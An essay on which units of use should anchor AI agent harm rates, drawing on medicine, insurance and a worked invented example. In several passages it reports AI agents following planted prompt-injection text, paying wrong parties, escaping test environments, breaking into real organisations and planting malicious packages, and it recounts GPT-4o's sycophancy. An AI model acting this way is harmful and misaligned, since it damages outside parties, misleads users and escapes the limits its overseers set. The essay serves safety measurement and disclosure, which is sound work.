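The company could announce that its agent had become twice as safe, and a critic could reply that it had become four times as dangerous. Both would have their arithmetic right. The rates diverge because the tasks became longer. An average task took 50 actions and half an hour in the first year, and 400 actions and four hours in the second. Task length plays the same role here as length of stay does in a hospital:

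harms per task = harms per action × actions per task

Half the harm per action and eight times as many actions per task make four times the harm per task.

Whether users are better off depends on what they got from the longer tasks. If each second-year task did the work of eight first-year tasks, the first-year agent would have caused 80 harms doing the same work, so 40 is a clear improvement. If the agent took eight times as many steps to reach the same result, each job became four times as dangerous. The figures in the table fit either explanation.

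Sorting the tasks by length would help. Suppose 60,000 of the second-year tasks were still half-hour jobs and caused 3 harms, while the other 40,000 averaged just over nine hours and caused 37. The half-hour jobs then had 0.5 harms per 10,000 tasks, down from 1 the year before. The agent seems to have become safer at the work it was already doing, and the overall rate per task rose because people also gave it much longer jobs. (Three harms is a small number. At the first year's rate we would expect six, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 15% of the time.)

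### What makes a good denominator

A good denominator passes four tests. It rises and falls with the opportunity for harm, so a change in the rate reflects a change in danger. Two people who count it get the same number. A company cannot inflate it without doing more useful work. The resulting rate helps somebody make a decision. Few units pass all four. Patient-days, for example, are easy to count and hard to inflate, but they only approximate how many chances patients have to fall.

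Insurers face a similar choice when they pick an exposure base, the unit they price and then multiply by the number of units a customer has. Actuaries usually want one that is roughly proportional to expected losses, easy to verify and hard for the customer to manipulate. They also prefer one that the industry already uses, because a new unit makes old loss records hard to compare. Losses from driving depend on how far people drive, but car insurers traditionally charged per car per year because they had no good way to check mileage. The preference for familiar units matters little for AI agents, since there are hardly any old loss records.

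Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for an AI insurance premium. Its core is the cost of a harm, times the probability of harm per unit of exposure, times the exposure. The usual stand-ins for exposure are a company's size or revenue, which Trout and colleagues consider crude. Suppose two firms have the same revenue, but one uses an agent for 1,000 tasks a year and the other for a million. If each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm and a harm costs $20,000, the expected annual losses are $200 and $200,000. An insurer that priced by revenue would have to charge both firms about $100,000 to break even. The first firm would refuse, and the insurer would be left covering the second at half the price it needs.

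The table below lists the main candidates for AI agents.

| Unit | Closest medical unit | What could enlarge it without more useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Dose | Splitting one command into several |
| Task or run | Admission | Splitting one job into several, or retrying failed work |
| Agent-hour | Patient-day | Slower software, or time spent waiting |
| User | Inhabitant | Free accounts that people rarely use |
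| Token or dollar | None in common use | Longer reasoning, or higher prices |
| Risky action | Procedure | Classing more actions as risky |
| Hour of skilled human work | None in common use | Generous estimates of how long people would take |

### Actions and tasks

Software logs actions automatically, and an agent can hardly do harm without taking one. But most actions can't hurt anybody. Suppose a developer trains its agent to reread every file after changing it, and the average task grows from 50 actions to 100. If the rereading prevents no harm, harm per task stays the same and harm per action falls by half.

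The number of actions also depends on how an agent works. One agent might rename a thousand files in a thousand actions, while another might do it in two, by writing a short program and running it. If both made the same mistakes, the second would have a far higher harm rate per action. Harm per action is therefore a poor way to compare two companies' agents, but it works better for successive versions of the same agent, as long as its way of working has not changed much.

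Tasks are closer to what users care about, but they have no obvious boundaries. A hospital records when each admission starts and ends, whereas a user who asks an agent for a booking page, then a different colour, then a payment form may have given it one task or three.

Counting runs avoids that judgement but makes agents that fail more often look safer. Suppose users rerun an agent until it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs takes two runs per task on average, so its harm rate per run is half its rate per task. An agent that succeeds in only a quarter of its runs takes four, so with the same harm per task, its rate per run would be half the first agent's. Counting transcripts can also exaggerate use, because an agent that delegates parts of a job to ten other agents may leave eleven transcripts for a single task.

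### Agent-hours, users, tokens and money

A patient-day is always 24 hours of a person's life, but an agent-hour can contain almost any amount of activity. If faster chips let the agent in the example do its second-year work in 200,000 hours instead of 400,000, harm per agent-hour would double even though the actions and the 40 harms stayed the same. Time spent waiting for a program to finish lowers the rate by adding hours with little activity. Harm per agent-hour is still useful for estimating how often the people supervising agents should expect a harm. A team that runs 50 agents for an eight-hour shift uses 400 agent-hours, so at 1 harm per 10,000 agent-hours it should expect a harm about once every 25 shifts.

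Harm per user, like anaesthesia deaths per million inhabitants, doesn't account for how much each person uses the service. In the example it stayed the same because each user's agents took 2,000 actions instead of 1,000, but each action was half as likely to do harm. User counts are also easy to inflate with dormant accounts, and a company with 500 employees may count as one user or 500. Agents may also harm people who aren't users.

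Companies track tokens and spending carefully for billing, but neither is a good measure of the opportunity for harm. Longer reasoning inflates token counts, and Trout and colleagues add that providers don't count tokens uniformly and that Google's total is especially inflated because it builds AI into every search. Spending depends on prices as well as use, so if a developer halved its prices and customers did the same work, harm per dollar would double. Invoices are easy to check, though, so an insurer might reasonably use spending until it has a better measure.

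### Counting only the risky actions

The equivalent of a rate per operation is a rate per action that could do the harm in question, such as a command that can delete data. Trout and colleagues include the frequency of high-impact actions among the usage records that insurers would want from model providers. These actions include changes to outside systems, financial transactions and running code.

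Sorting actions this way could change the conclusion about the invented company. Suppose all the harms were lost data, and 1% of its agent's actions could delete or overwrite data in the first year and 0.5% in the second. The agent then took 100,000 risky actions in the first year and 200,000 in the second. Harm per 10,000 risky actions was 2 in both years, so the apparent improvement per action came entirely from adding actions that couldn't delete or overwrite data. If the share had stayed at 1%, the rate per risky action would have halved too.

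*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers planted hazards in the material agents worked with and recorded whether the planted text ever reached the agent. The "injection" hazard was text meant to hijack the agent. The "authority" hazard could lead the agent to pay the wrong party, and the "boundary" hazard could lead it to write to an app it had not been given. Each row covers about 33,000 runs by many models, and the figures for all runs can be calculated from the other columns.

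| Hazard | Planted text reached the agent | Misbehaved, all runs | Misbehaved, when the text reached it | Misbehaved, when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 74.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 7.1% |
| Boundary | 59.9% | 17% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| Injection | 53.4% | 11% | 20.4% | 0.2% |

Dividing by all runs nearly halves the injection rate, because in almost half of them the agent never encountered the planted text. It can also change how a model compares with the average. Qwen3.5 122B fell for injections in 10% of all its runs, slightly below the 11% for all models together. But it encountered the planted text in only 44% of its runs, and it fell for the injection in 22% of those, slightly above the overall 20.4%. The differences are small, but they show how an agent can look safer merely because it reads less.

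The last column shows what a narrow denominator misses. Agents sometimes paid the wrong party or wrote to the wrong app without any prompting from the planted text. A rate that covered only the runs where the text reached the agent would miss about 5% of the authority cases and 11% of the boundary cases, but under 1% of the injection cases. The narrow rate is therefore best for harms with a single known trigger.

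Harm per risky action also has the same flaw as infections per catheter-day. If a developer taught its agent to avoid unnecessary deletions, those that remained would probably be the difficult ones, and harm per deletion could rise while total harm fell. A developer that publishes harm per risky action should also publish how often its agents take risky actions. "Risky" needs a careful definition too, because "running code" covers most of what a coding agent does, and a company that classed more actions as risky would lower its rate.

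### Hours of skilled human work

Unlike these units, the time a skilled person would have needed for the same tasks measures how much work the agent got done. Dividing harm by that time also allows agents to be compared with people, much as dividing by miles allows automated cars to be compared with human drivers.

Suppose the first-year tasks in the example would have taken a skilled person one hour each, and the second-year tasks ten. The agent then did 200,000 hours of human work in the first year and caused 10 harms per 100,000 hours. In the second year it did a million hours and caused 4 per 100,000. If human staff cause 5 harms per 100,000 hours of the same work, the agent went from twice as harmful as the staff to slightly less harmful. But if the second-year tasks would also have taken a person one hour each, the agent caused 40 harms per 100,000 hours that year, eight times as many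 as the staff.

METR already measures tasks this way. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If people always gave agents the longest tasks they could handle, and harm per hour of work stayed the same, harm per task would also rise about tenfold a year. To keep harm per task level, developers would have to cut harm per hour of work by about 90% every year. The eightfold growth in the example would take just under 11 months at METR's pace.

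The tasks people give to agents are probably growing in length more slowly than METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam (2026), compares extrapolations of METR's benchmark measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios suggest that METR's trend cannot substitute for data on how long real tasks are. They do not show that METR's measurements are wrong, because they apply only to the extrapolations.

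Human time is also hard to measure precisely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time of the time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would be much larger than the difference above between 4 harms per 100,000 hours for the agent and 5 for the staff. A company that used the same method every year could still learn whether its own rate was rising or falling.

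Estimates from tests may not carry over to ordinary work either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs and that agents did worse on messier ones. A developer would have to estimate the human time for hundreds of thousands of real tasks, presumably with another AI model, and generous estimates would lower its harm rate. The developer would also need a rule for failed tasks, because an agent can do harm without producing any usable work. The fairest rule is probably to count harms from every task but human hours only from completed ones.

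### Anthropic's transcript searches

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests, after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's tests its model, Claude, had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test machines connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. It attacked the same company in four of the six, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

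In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to security, and logs of agents working for other agents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the same four incidents, in seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

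| Denominator | Number | Runs with a break-in | Per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests in the first review | 141,006 | 6 | 4,255 |
| Transcripts flagged in the second search | 9.2 million | 7 | 76 |
| All transcripts in the second search | 481 million | 7 | 1.5 |

The rate fell almost 3,000-fold, from about 4 per 100,000 to 1.5 per 100 million, while the number of known break-ins rose by one. Most of the added transcripts presumably came from work in which Claude was not told to attack anything and had no internet connection. The news site BTW Media argues that even the first figure is not a failure rate, because the 141,006 runs differ in model, configuration, date and opportunity. It describes the 141,006 runs as the scope of a review, and that description fits the other two denominators as well.

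The break-ins should be divided by the number of runs in which Claude had live internet access by mistake and an instruction to break into something. The 141,006 runs are a wider group, which the company selected because Claude could have obtained access, and the July report does not give the number of machines that were actually connected. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts are not a substitute, because a web address can appear in a transcript from a sealed machine. If 7,000 runs had live access, about one in 1,000 ended in a break-in, but if only 70 did, the rate was one in ten. The lower rate would suggest a rare lapse, while the higher one would suggest that nobody should connect the model to the internet during such a test.

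Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the rate could be high in the worst conditions. The company simulated a faulty test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a booby-trapped software package. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 22%, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that a fixed test would probably give lower rates, because the AI system running the simulation was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour. It also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. The missing number is the first term on the right of this equation:

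harm per run = share of runs in dangerous conditions × harm per run in those conditions

If 30% of the runs in dangerous conditions had led to break-ins in the original tests, the six break-ins would imply only about 20 such runs out of 141,006. That is a rough guess based on an artificial test, but it suggests that an overall rate can be low largely because dangerous conditions are rare. Fixing the configuration would bring the overall rate close to zero without making Claude any less willing to attack real systems. A customer who connected the same model to the internet for similar work would need to know the break-in rate in dangerous conditions, not the overall rate.

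Runs also differ in how much opportunity for harm they offer. Each of the seven break-ins involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which allowed far more opportunity than a short test would. The numerator is also hard to define. One run published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, which could count as one harm or as 15.

Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it applies for customers, so none of these rates describes ordinary use. Its list omits a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The case therefore belongs in a rate for all security tests on the live internet, but not in one for runs with *mistaken*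 access.

### Different questions need different units

Santoro argues that each of his three denominators for medical AI (outputs, clinicians' decisions and patient encounters) also implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output focuses on the system and its developer, even if no clinician saw the output. A rate per decision focuses on the clinician and the system together, and a rate per encounter focuses on the hospital that chose to use the system.

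For AI agents, the rough equivalent of an output is an action, that of a clinician's decision is an action a person approved, and that of an encounter is a whole task. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 20 commands, the user approves them all without reading, and one deletes a database. Counting harm per action attributes the deletion to the agent, while counting harm per approved action raises the question of whether the approval step protects anyone. If users approve nearly everything, the developer should probably redesign that step instead of blaming them.

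Santoro also wants medical rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a group that fares much worse. An average over all of an agent's customers could likewise hide one badly configured installation that accounts for most of the harm.

A user deciding whether to give an agent a task needs to know the rate of harm per task for tasks of similar length and kind. In the invented example, the overall rate of 4 harms per 10,000 tasks would mislead almost everyone, because the rate was 0.5 for half-hour tasks and about 9 for long ones.

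A firm deciding whether to replace staff with agents needs to know the harm per hour's worth of skilled human work, because that is the only unit here that applies to both. Once the agents are running, harm per agent-hour is more useful for planning supervision, and the firm can use harm per risky action to check whether a new safeguard works.

An insurer needs the unit that best predicts claims. High-impact actions, priced separately by type, are the most promising, because a payment and a deleted file have different costs. Counts of these actions are also the hardest to obtain, so early policies will probably rely on spending or tasks. The probability of harm must be measured per the same unit that it is multiplied by. An insurer that estimated the probability per task and multiplied it by the number of actions would overcharge the invented company 50-fold in the first year and 400-fold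 in the second.

A regulator's first concern is total harm, and harm per user helps it judge whether the average user's risk is growing. The regulator should count harm to those who never chose to use the product, such as the organisations that Claude broke into. To find defects, it also needs harm per risky opportunity, because an average over all use can hide a dangerous feature that few people have switched on.

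No unit serves all of these purposes, so Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they use operational data to compare systems. It specifies the capability, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data were produced and what the system is being compared with. A contract for Anthropic's searches would have shown immediately that 141,006 and 481 million are answers to different questions.

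### What developers should publish

Developers should publish counts as well as rates, because outsiders can calculate any rate they need from the counts but usually can't convert one rate into another. A minimum set, every quarter and for each version of a model, would include:

- active users, tasks, actions and agent-hours
- tasks grouped by length, with the method for estimating human time if the developer uses it
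- high-impact actions of each type, such as deletions and payments
- harms by severity, with the number of tasks in each group that led to one
- how many transcripts the developer searched for harm, how it searched them, and an estimate of the share of harms it missed

The last item matters because even a careful search can miss cases. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, and other developers may have looked less thoroughly. A developer could estimate the share of harms its search misses by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

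The harms counted also have to match the unit they are divided by. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of disclosed failures and security tests, contains 487 records, but the agent acted in only 380. The rest include cases where somebody attacked the AI system or a person acted on what it had written. Dividing all 487 by the number of agent actions would overstate the harm rate per action by 28%. A rate per user might reasonably include some of the other cases, since a user can lose money by following bad advice.

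Each incident report needs enough detail for others to work out what kind of exposure the harm came from. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study that tried to reproduce publicly reported agent incidents, found that reports seldom give the model's version, its instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Twelve replications failed, mostly for lack of such details. The study also found that most harm outside the laboratory involved no attacker, so a developer that reported only how often its agent resists attacks would leave out most of that harm. It recommends judging harm by what changed in the agent's environment and does not accept an agent's account of its own actions as evidence.

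Companies may object that usage figures are commercially sensitive. Rounding the denominator to two significant figures would reduce that problem and change the rate by about 5% at most, whereas the choice between tasks and actions changed the trend eightfold in the invented example.

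## Which harms does no rate per unit of use describe?

Even with complete counts of tasks, actions and harms, a rate would not describe some dangers, because it is an average and very different risks can have the same average. Suppose two companies each have a fleet of AI agents that makes one million runs a year. In the first fleet, each run independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. In the second, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a shared flaw makes every run fail, and otherwise none fail.

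| | Independent fleet | Identical fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Expected failures per 100,000 runs | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 1 in 22,000 | 99.999% |
| Failures in a typical year | 4 to 17 | 0 |
| Failures in a 1-in-100,000 year | about 26 | 1,000,000 |

If each failure costs $20,000, both fleets lose $200,000 a year on average. The company with the independent fleet can budget for that, since even a terrible year would cost it about $520,000. The company with the identical fleet will almost certainly lose nothing, but it has a tiny chance of losing $20 billion.

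Past results don't reveal the difference soon enough. After a year of a million runs without a failure, the rule of three would put the identical fleet's failure rate below 3 per million runs, although its expected rate is 10 per million. The rule requires independent runs, but these runs amount to a single test of the shared model. A developer would have to count model updates instead of runs to learn how often such flaws occur. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 updates contain such a flaw would take about 300 clean updates, or 25 years at one a month.

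Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, simulated customer-service agents that lost $59 each on average. To cover losses 99% of the time, a company with one agent would need to set aside $2,245. With 256 independent agents it would need $153 per agent, because a loss on one is usually offset by the absence of losses on others. With 256 agents that share a model, it would need $782 per agent, about five times as much. Nagaraj and Lee chose the strength of the correlation, so the simulation illustrates the cost of correlated failure but doesn't measure how correlated real agents are.

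### Why copies of a model fail together

A thousand copies of one model will tend to misread an ambiguous form in the same way, whereas a thousand clerks will make different mistakes. A message that hijacks one copy will probably hijack the others, and a bad update reaches all of them at about the same time. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it a week later because many users found it sycophantic, for example in reinforcing people's delusions.

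Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so at least one of them must supply more than a quarter. The 80% figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and is best treated as approximate. Three cloud companies also provide roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on, and researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce.

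Trout and colleagues also give reasons to expect less correlation than these shares suggest. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies replace software so quickly that hidden flaws have less time to spread. But backups are most useful in an outage, since a developer whose model is confidently wrong may not notice any reason to switch.

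Buying from more providers may also help less than one would hope. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Whether this is true outside finance is unknown, but software offers some supporting evidence. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), five coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the versions failed in the same places. The problem isn't unique to AI. A well-known experiment in the 1980s showed that human programmers working separately also make some of the same mistakes as each other.

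Correlated agents can do harm even if none of them malfunctions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that competing firms' agents may settle on the same strategy without the firms agreeing to it, and that content-monitoring systems could come to make the same mistakes about what people should be allowed to say. If one platform wrongly removes a post, the writer can post it elsewhere, unless every platform makes the same mistake.

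### The contaminated steroid injections of 2012

Medicine had a correlated failure in 2012, when a pharmacy in Massachusetts shipped three batches of an injectable steroid contaminated with mould. Smith, Derado and colleagues (2015) report in *Estimated Deaths and Illnesses Averted During Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* that 17,675 vials went to 75 clinics in 23 states and that 13,534 people may have received the drug. *Healthcare-associated fungal outbreaks* reports that 751 of them had developed infections by October 2013 and 64 had died. Renfrow, Frenkel and Hsu (2017), in *Fungal Contamination of Methylprednisolone Causing Recurrent Lumbosacral Intradural Abscess*, give totals of 753 infections and 61 deaths.

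A clinic's own infection rate per injection would not have warned it, because the risk depended on the batch and on how long the vial had been on the shelf. A careful clinic with thousands of safe injections behind it was in as much danger as a careless one with the same vials. For one batch, Smith and colleagues estimate 1.6 cases of meningitis or stroke per 1,000 ml in the first week of use. They predict that the figure would have reached about 419 if clinics had used the whole batch. Most patients received 1 ml, so the risk per injection would have risen from about 0.2% to 42%.

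The response depended on knowing where the vials had gone. The pharmacy recalled the three batches one day after learning that they were the likely cause, and two days later health officials began contacting everyone who might have received them. Smith and colleagues estimate that the recall prevented 153 cases of meningitis or stroke by mid-October, with a range of 61 to 467. They estimate that the recall, together with earlier diagnosis and treatment, prevented about 124 deaths.

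The AI equivalent is a record of which customers use which version of a model, and a tested way to withdraw it. A developer can withdraw a model much faster than a pharmacy can retrieve vials, but a faulty update also spreads much faster than a drug.

Insurers can describe this kind of risk by estimating the largest loss that a single cause could produce. Trout and colleagues want specialist firms to do this for AI by estimating the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years from a particular scenario. They also want insurers to track what share of agents depend on the same providers, which they say nobody does systematically. For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding large outages at model providers from coverage and limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars.

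### Attackers choose their moment

Accidents tend to increase with use because each use is another chance for something to go wrong. Deliberate attacks don't follow this pattern, because an attacker may not act until enough companies use a model to make the attack profitable. Suppose a criminal would have to spend $10 million to find a way to hijack every agent built on a certain model, and could then steal $50,000 from each company that uses one. If 100 companies use the model, he would lose $5 million, so he doesn't try. If 1,000 companies use it, he would make $40 million. The agents could complete any number of tasks at the first 100 companies without an attack, and this record would be no evidence that they would remain free of attacks once more than 200 companies use the model.

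Nagaraj and Lee argue more generally that attacking a shared model becomes more profitable as more agents use it, while the cost stays about the same. With better defences or a greater risk of getting caught, more agents must use the model before an attack is worthwhile. Most criminals prefer easier targets, but a hostile government that wants to cause disruption may hardly care about the cost. The economists conclude that past cyberattacks, which were mostly criminal and did little lasting damage, are a poor guide to the worst case, and that a longer record of similar attacks would not fix this. They have no data on how real attackers choose targets, but their conclusion only requires that some attackers care much less about cost than others.

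Attackers also don't report their failures, so the number of attempts is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues, whose trajectory method compares trends in harm and exposure, tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms using annual reports from the telecoms company Verizon. In these data, 87% of the recorded incidents at large financial firms in one year were confirmed data breaches, and 96% in the next. These shares are probably so high because firms deal with failed attacks internally and Verizon never hears about them. The numerator was also hard to interpret, because breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The team concluded that the trend could not be classified.

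It reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes. Americans made about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud to the FBI in 2025, up from 48,000 in 2024. Only 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The number of deepfake cases could therefore differ by a factor of 14 depending on the definition. Most victims never complain. One estimate, from surveys that ended in 2017, is that only 4.8% do. The right denominator would be the number of scam attempts, including the ones people ignored, and nobody records those.

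For fraud with cloned voices, the team could suggest estimating the number of vulnerable people from census data on age and surveys of how many people encounter scams. This number is a weak denominator. If criminals made twice as many calls to the same people, the rate would appear to double even if each call was no more likely to succeed.

Abraham and colleagues had to use an even more indirect measure for deepfakes. They counted the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight popular deepfake tools, and gave older stars less weight. Stars may reflect interest among programmers, but they don't measure how much a tool is used, because a curious student and a criminal gang that makes thousands of videos can each give it one star.

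Some rates are still useful for misuse. A survey could estimate how many adults per 1,000 lose money to deepfake fraud each year, as crime surveys do for burglary. That would measure the burden on the population, but not whether the tools had become more dangerous per use. Developers can also measure how often simulated attacks by their own testers succeed, but that rate is easy to misread. If 3 of 10,000 attacks succeed, the rate is 0.03%, but a criminal who discovers one of those three will use it every time.

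### Harms that should never happen

For some harms, such as an AI helping someone release a dangerous pathogen or shutting down a power grid, a single case is too many. Even a low rate can mean many cases, because AI systems are used so much. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, human review reduced irreversible catastrophes, such as large payments that nobody could recover, to about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions. That is within a limit of 1 per 1,000, but at a million sessions a year it would mean about 660 catastrophes, and the limit would allow 1,000.

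If no such harm has happened yet, there is also no count to divide by use. Abraham and colleagues call this phase "no evidenced occurrence" and stress that a lack of evidence that the harm has occurred doesn't show that it hasn't. Even three billion harm-free runs would show only that a catastrophe happens less than once per billion runs, so a company that makes ten billion runs a year could still expect up to ten catastrophes a year.

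Medicine deals with some of its worst errors without calculating a rate. In 2001 Ken Kizer, then head of the US National Quality Forum, introduced the term "never event" for errors such as operating on the wrong part of the body, leaving an instrument inside a patient or transfusing the wrong type of blood. These errors count as never events because hospitals know how to prevent them, for instance by marking the site before surgery and counting the instruments afterwards. In England, hospitals must report each never event and investigate which safeguard failed, and NHS England publishes the number of each type at each trust.

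The count is meant to start an inquiry, and one event is enough for that. It has the faults of any raw count, but it isn't meant to measure a trend. Suppose wrong-site surgery happens once per 100,000 operations. A hospital that performs 20,000 operations a year then has an 82% chance of a year without a case. If the risk per operation doubled, the chance would still be 67%, so the annual count is weak evidence of whether the hospital is getting better or worse. But an investigation of a single case can reveal that nobody had been marking the surgical site.

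This reply is convincing only if people use the counts in that way. Once the numbers for each trust are public, newspapers can rank hospitals by them, and managers have a reason to classify a borderline case as something else. The word "never" can also be misleading. English hospitals still report a few hundred never events a year, and in 2021 England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch argued that some events on the list had no strong safeguard against them. An inquiry into which safeguard failed is of limited use if the event had no strong safeguard to begin with.

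Developers could draw up a similar list of never events for AI agents, which might include breaking into a real organisation's systems, disabling monitoring, and making a large payment without approval. In Anthropic's searches, the rate of break-ins by Claude varied enormously with the denominator, but each of the four known incidents deserved an investigation. The findings of each inquiry into a never event matter much more than the total. But the incident reports that California and New York require will stay confidential, and the public will see only an annual summary.

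Investigating the first case is also too late if that case is a catastrophe. Developers would need to investigate near misses as well, such as an agent that tried to make a forbidden payment and failed only because the account was empty. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, because detection comes after the damage. They assume in their proof that human review cannot stop an irreversible action, an assumption that is too strong for an agent that has to wait for approval before acting. But reviewers miss things, and even a small share of misses adds up over millions of runs a year, so it is safer to make the worst actions impossible. If a coding agent has no need to delete the live customer database, the company can withhold the password.
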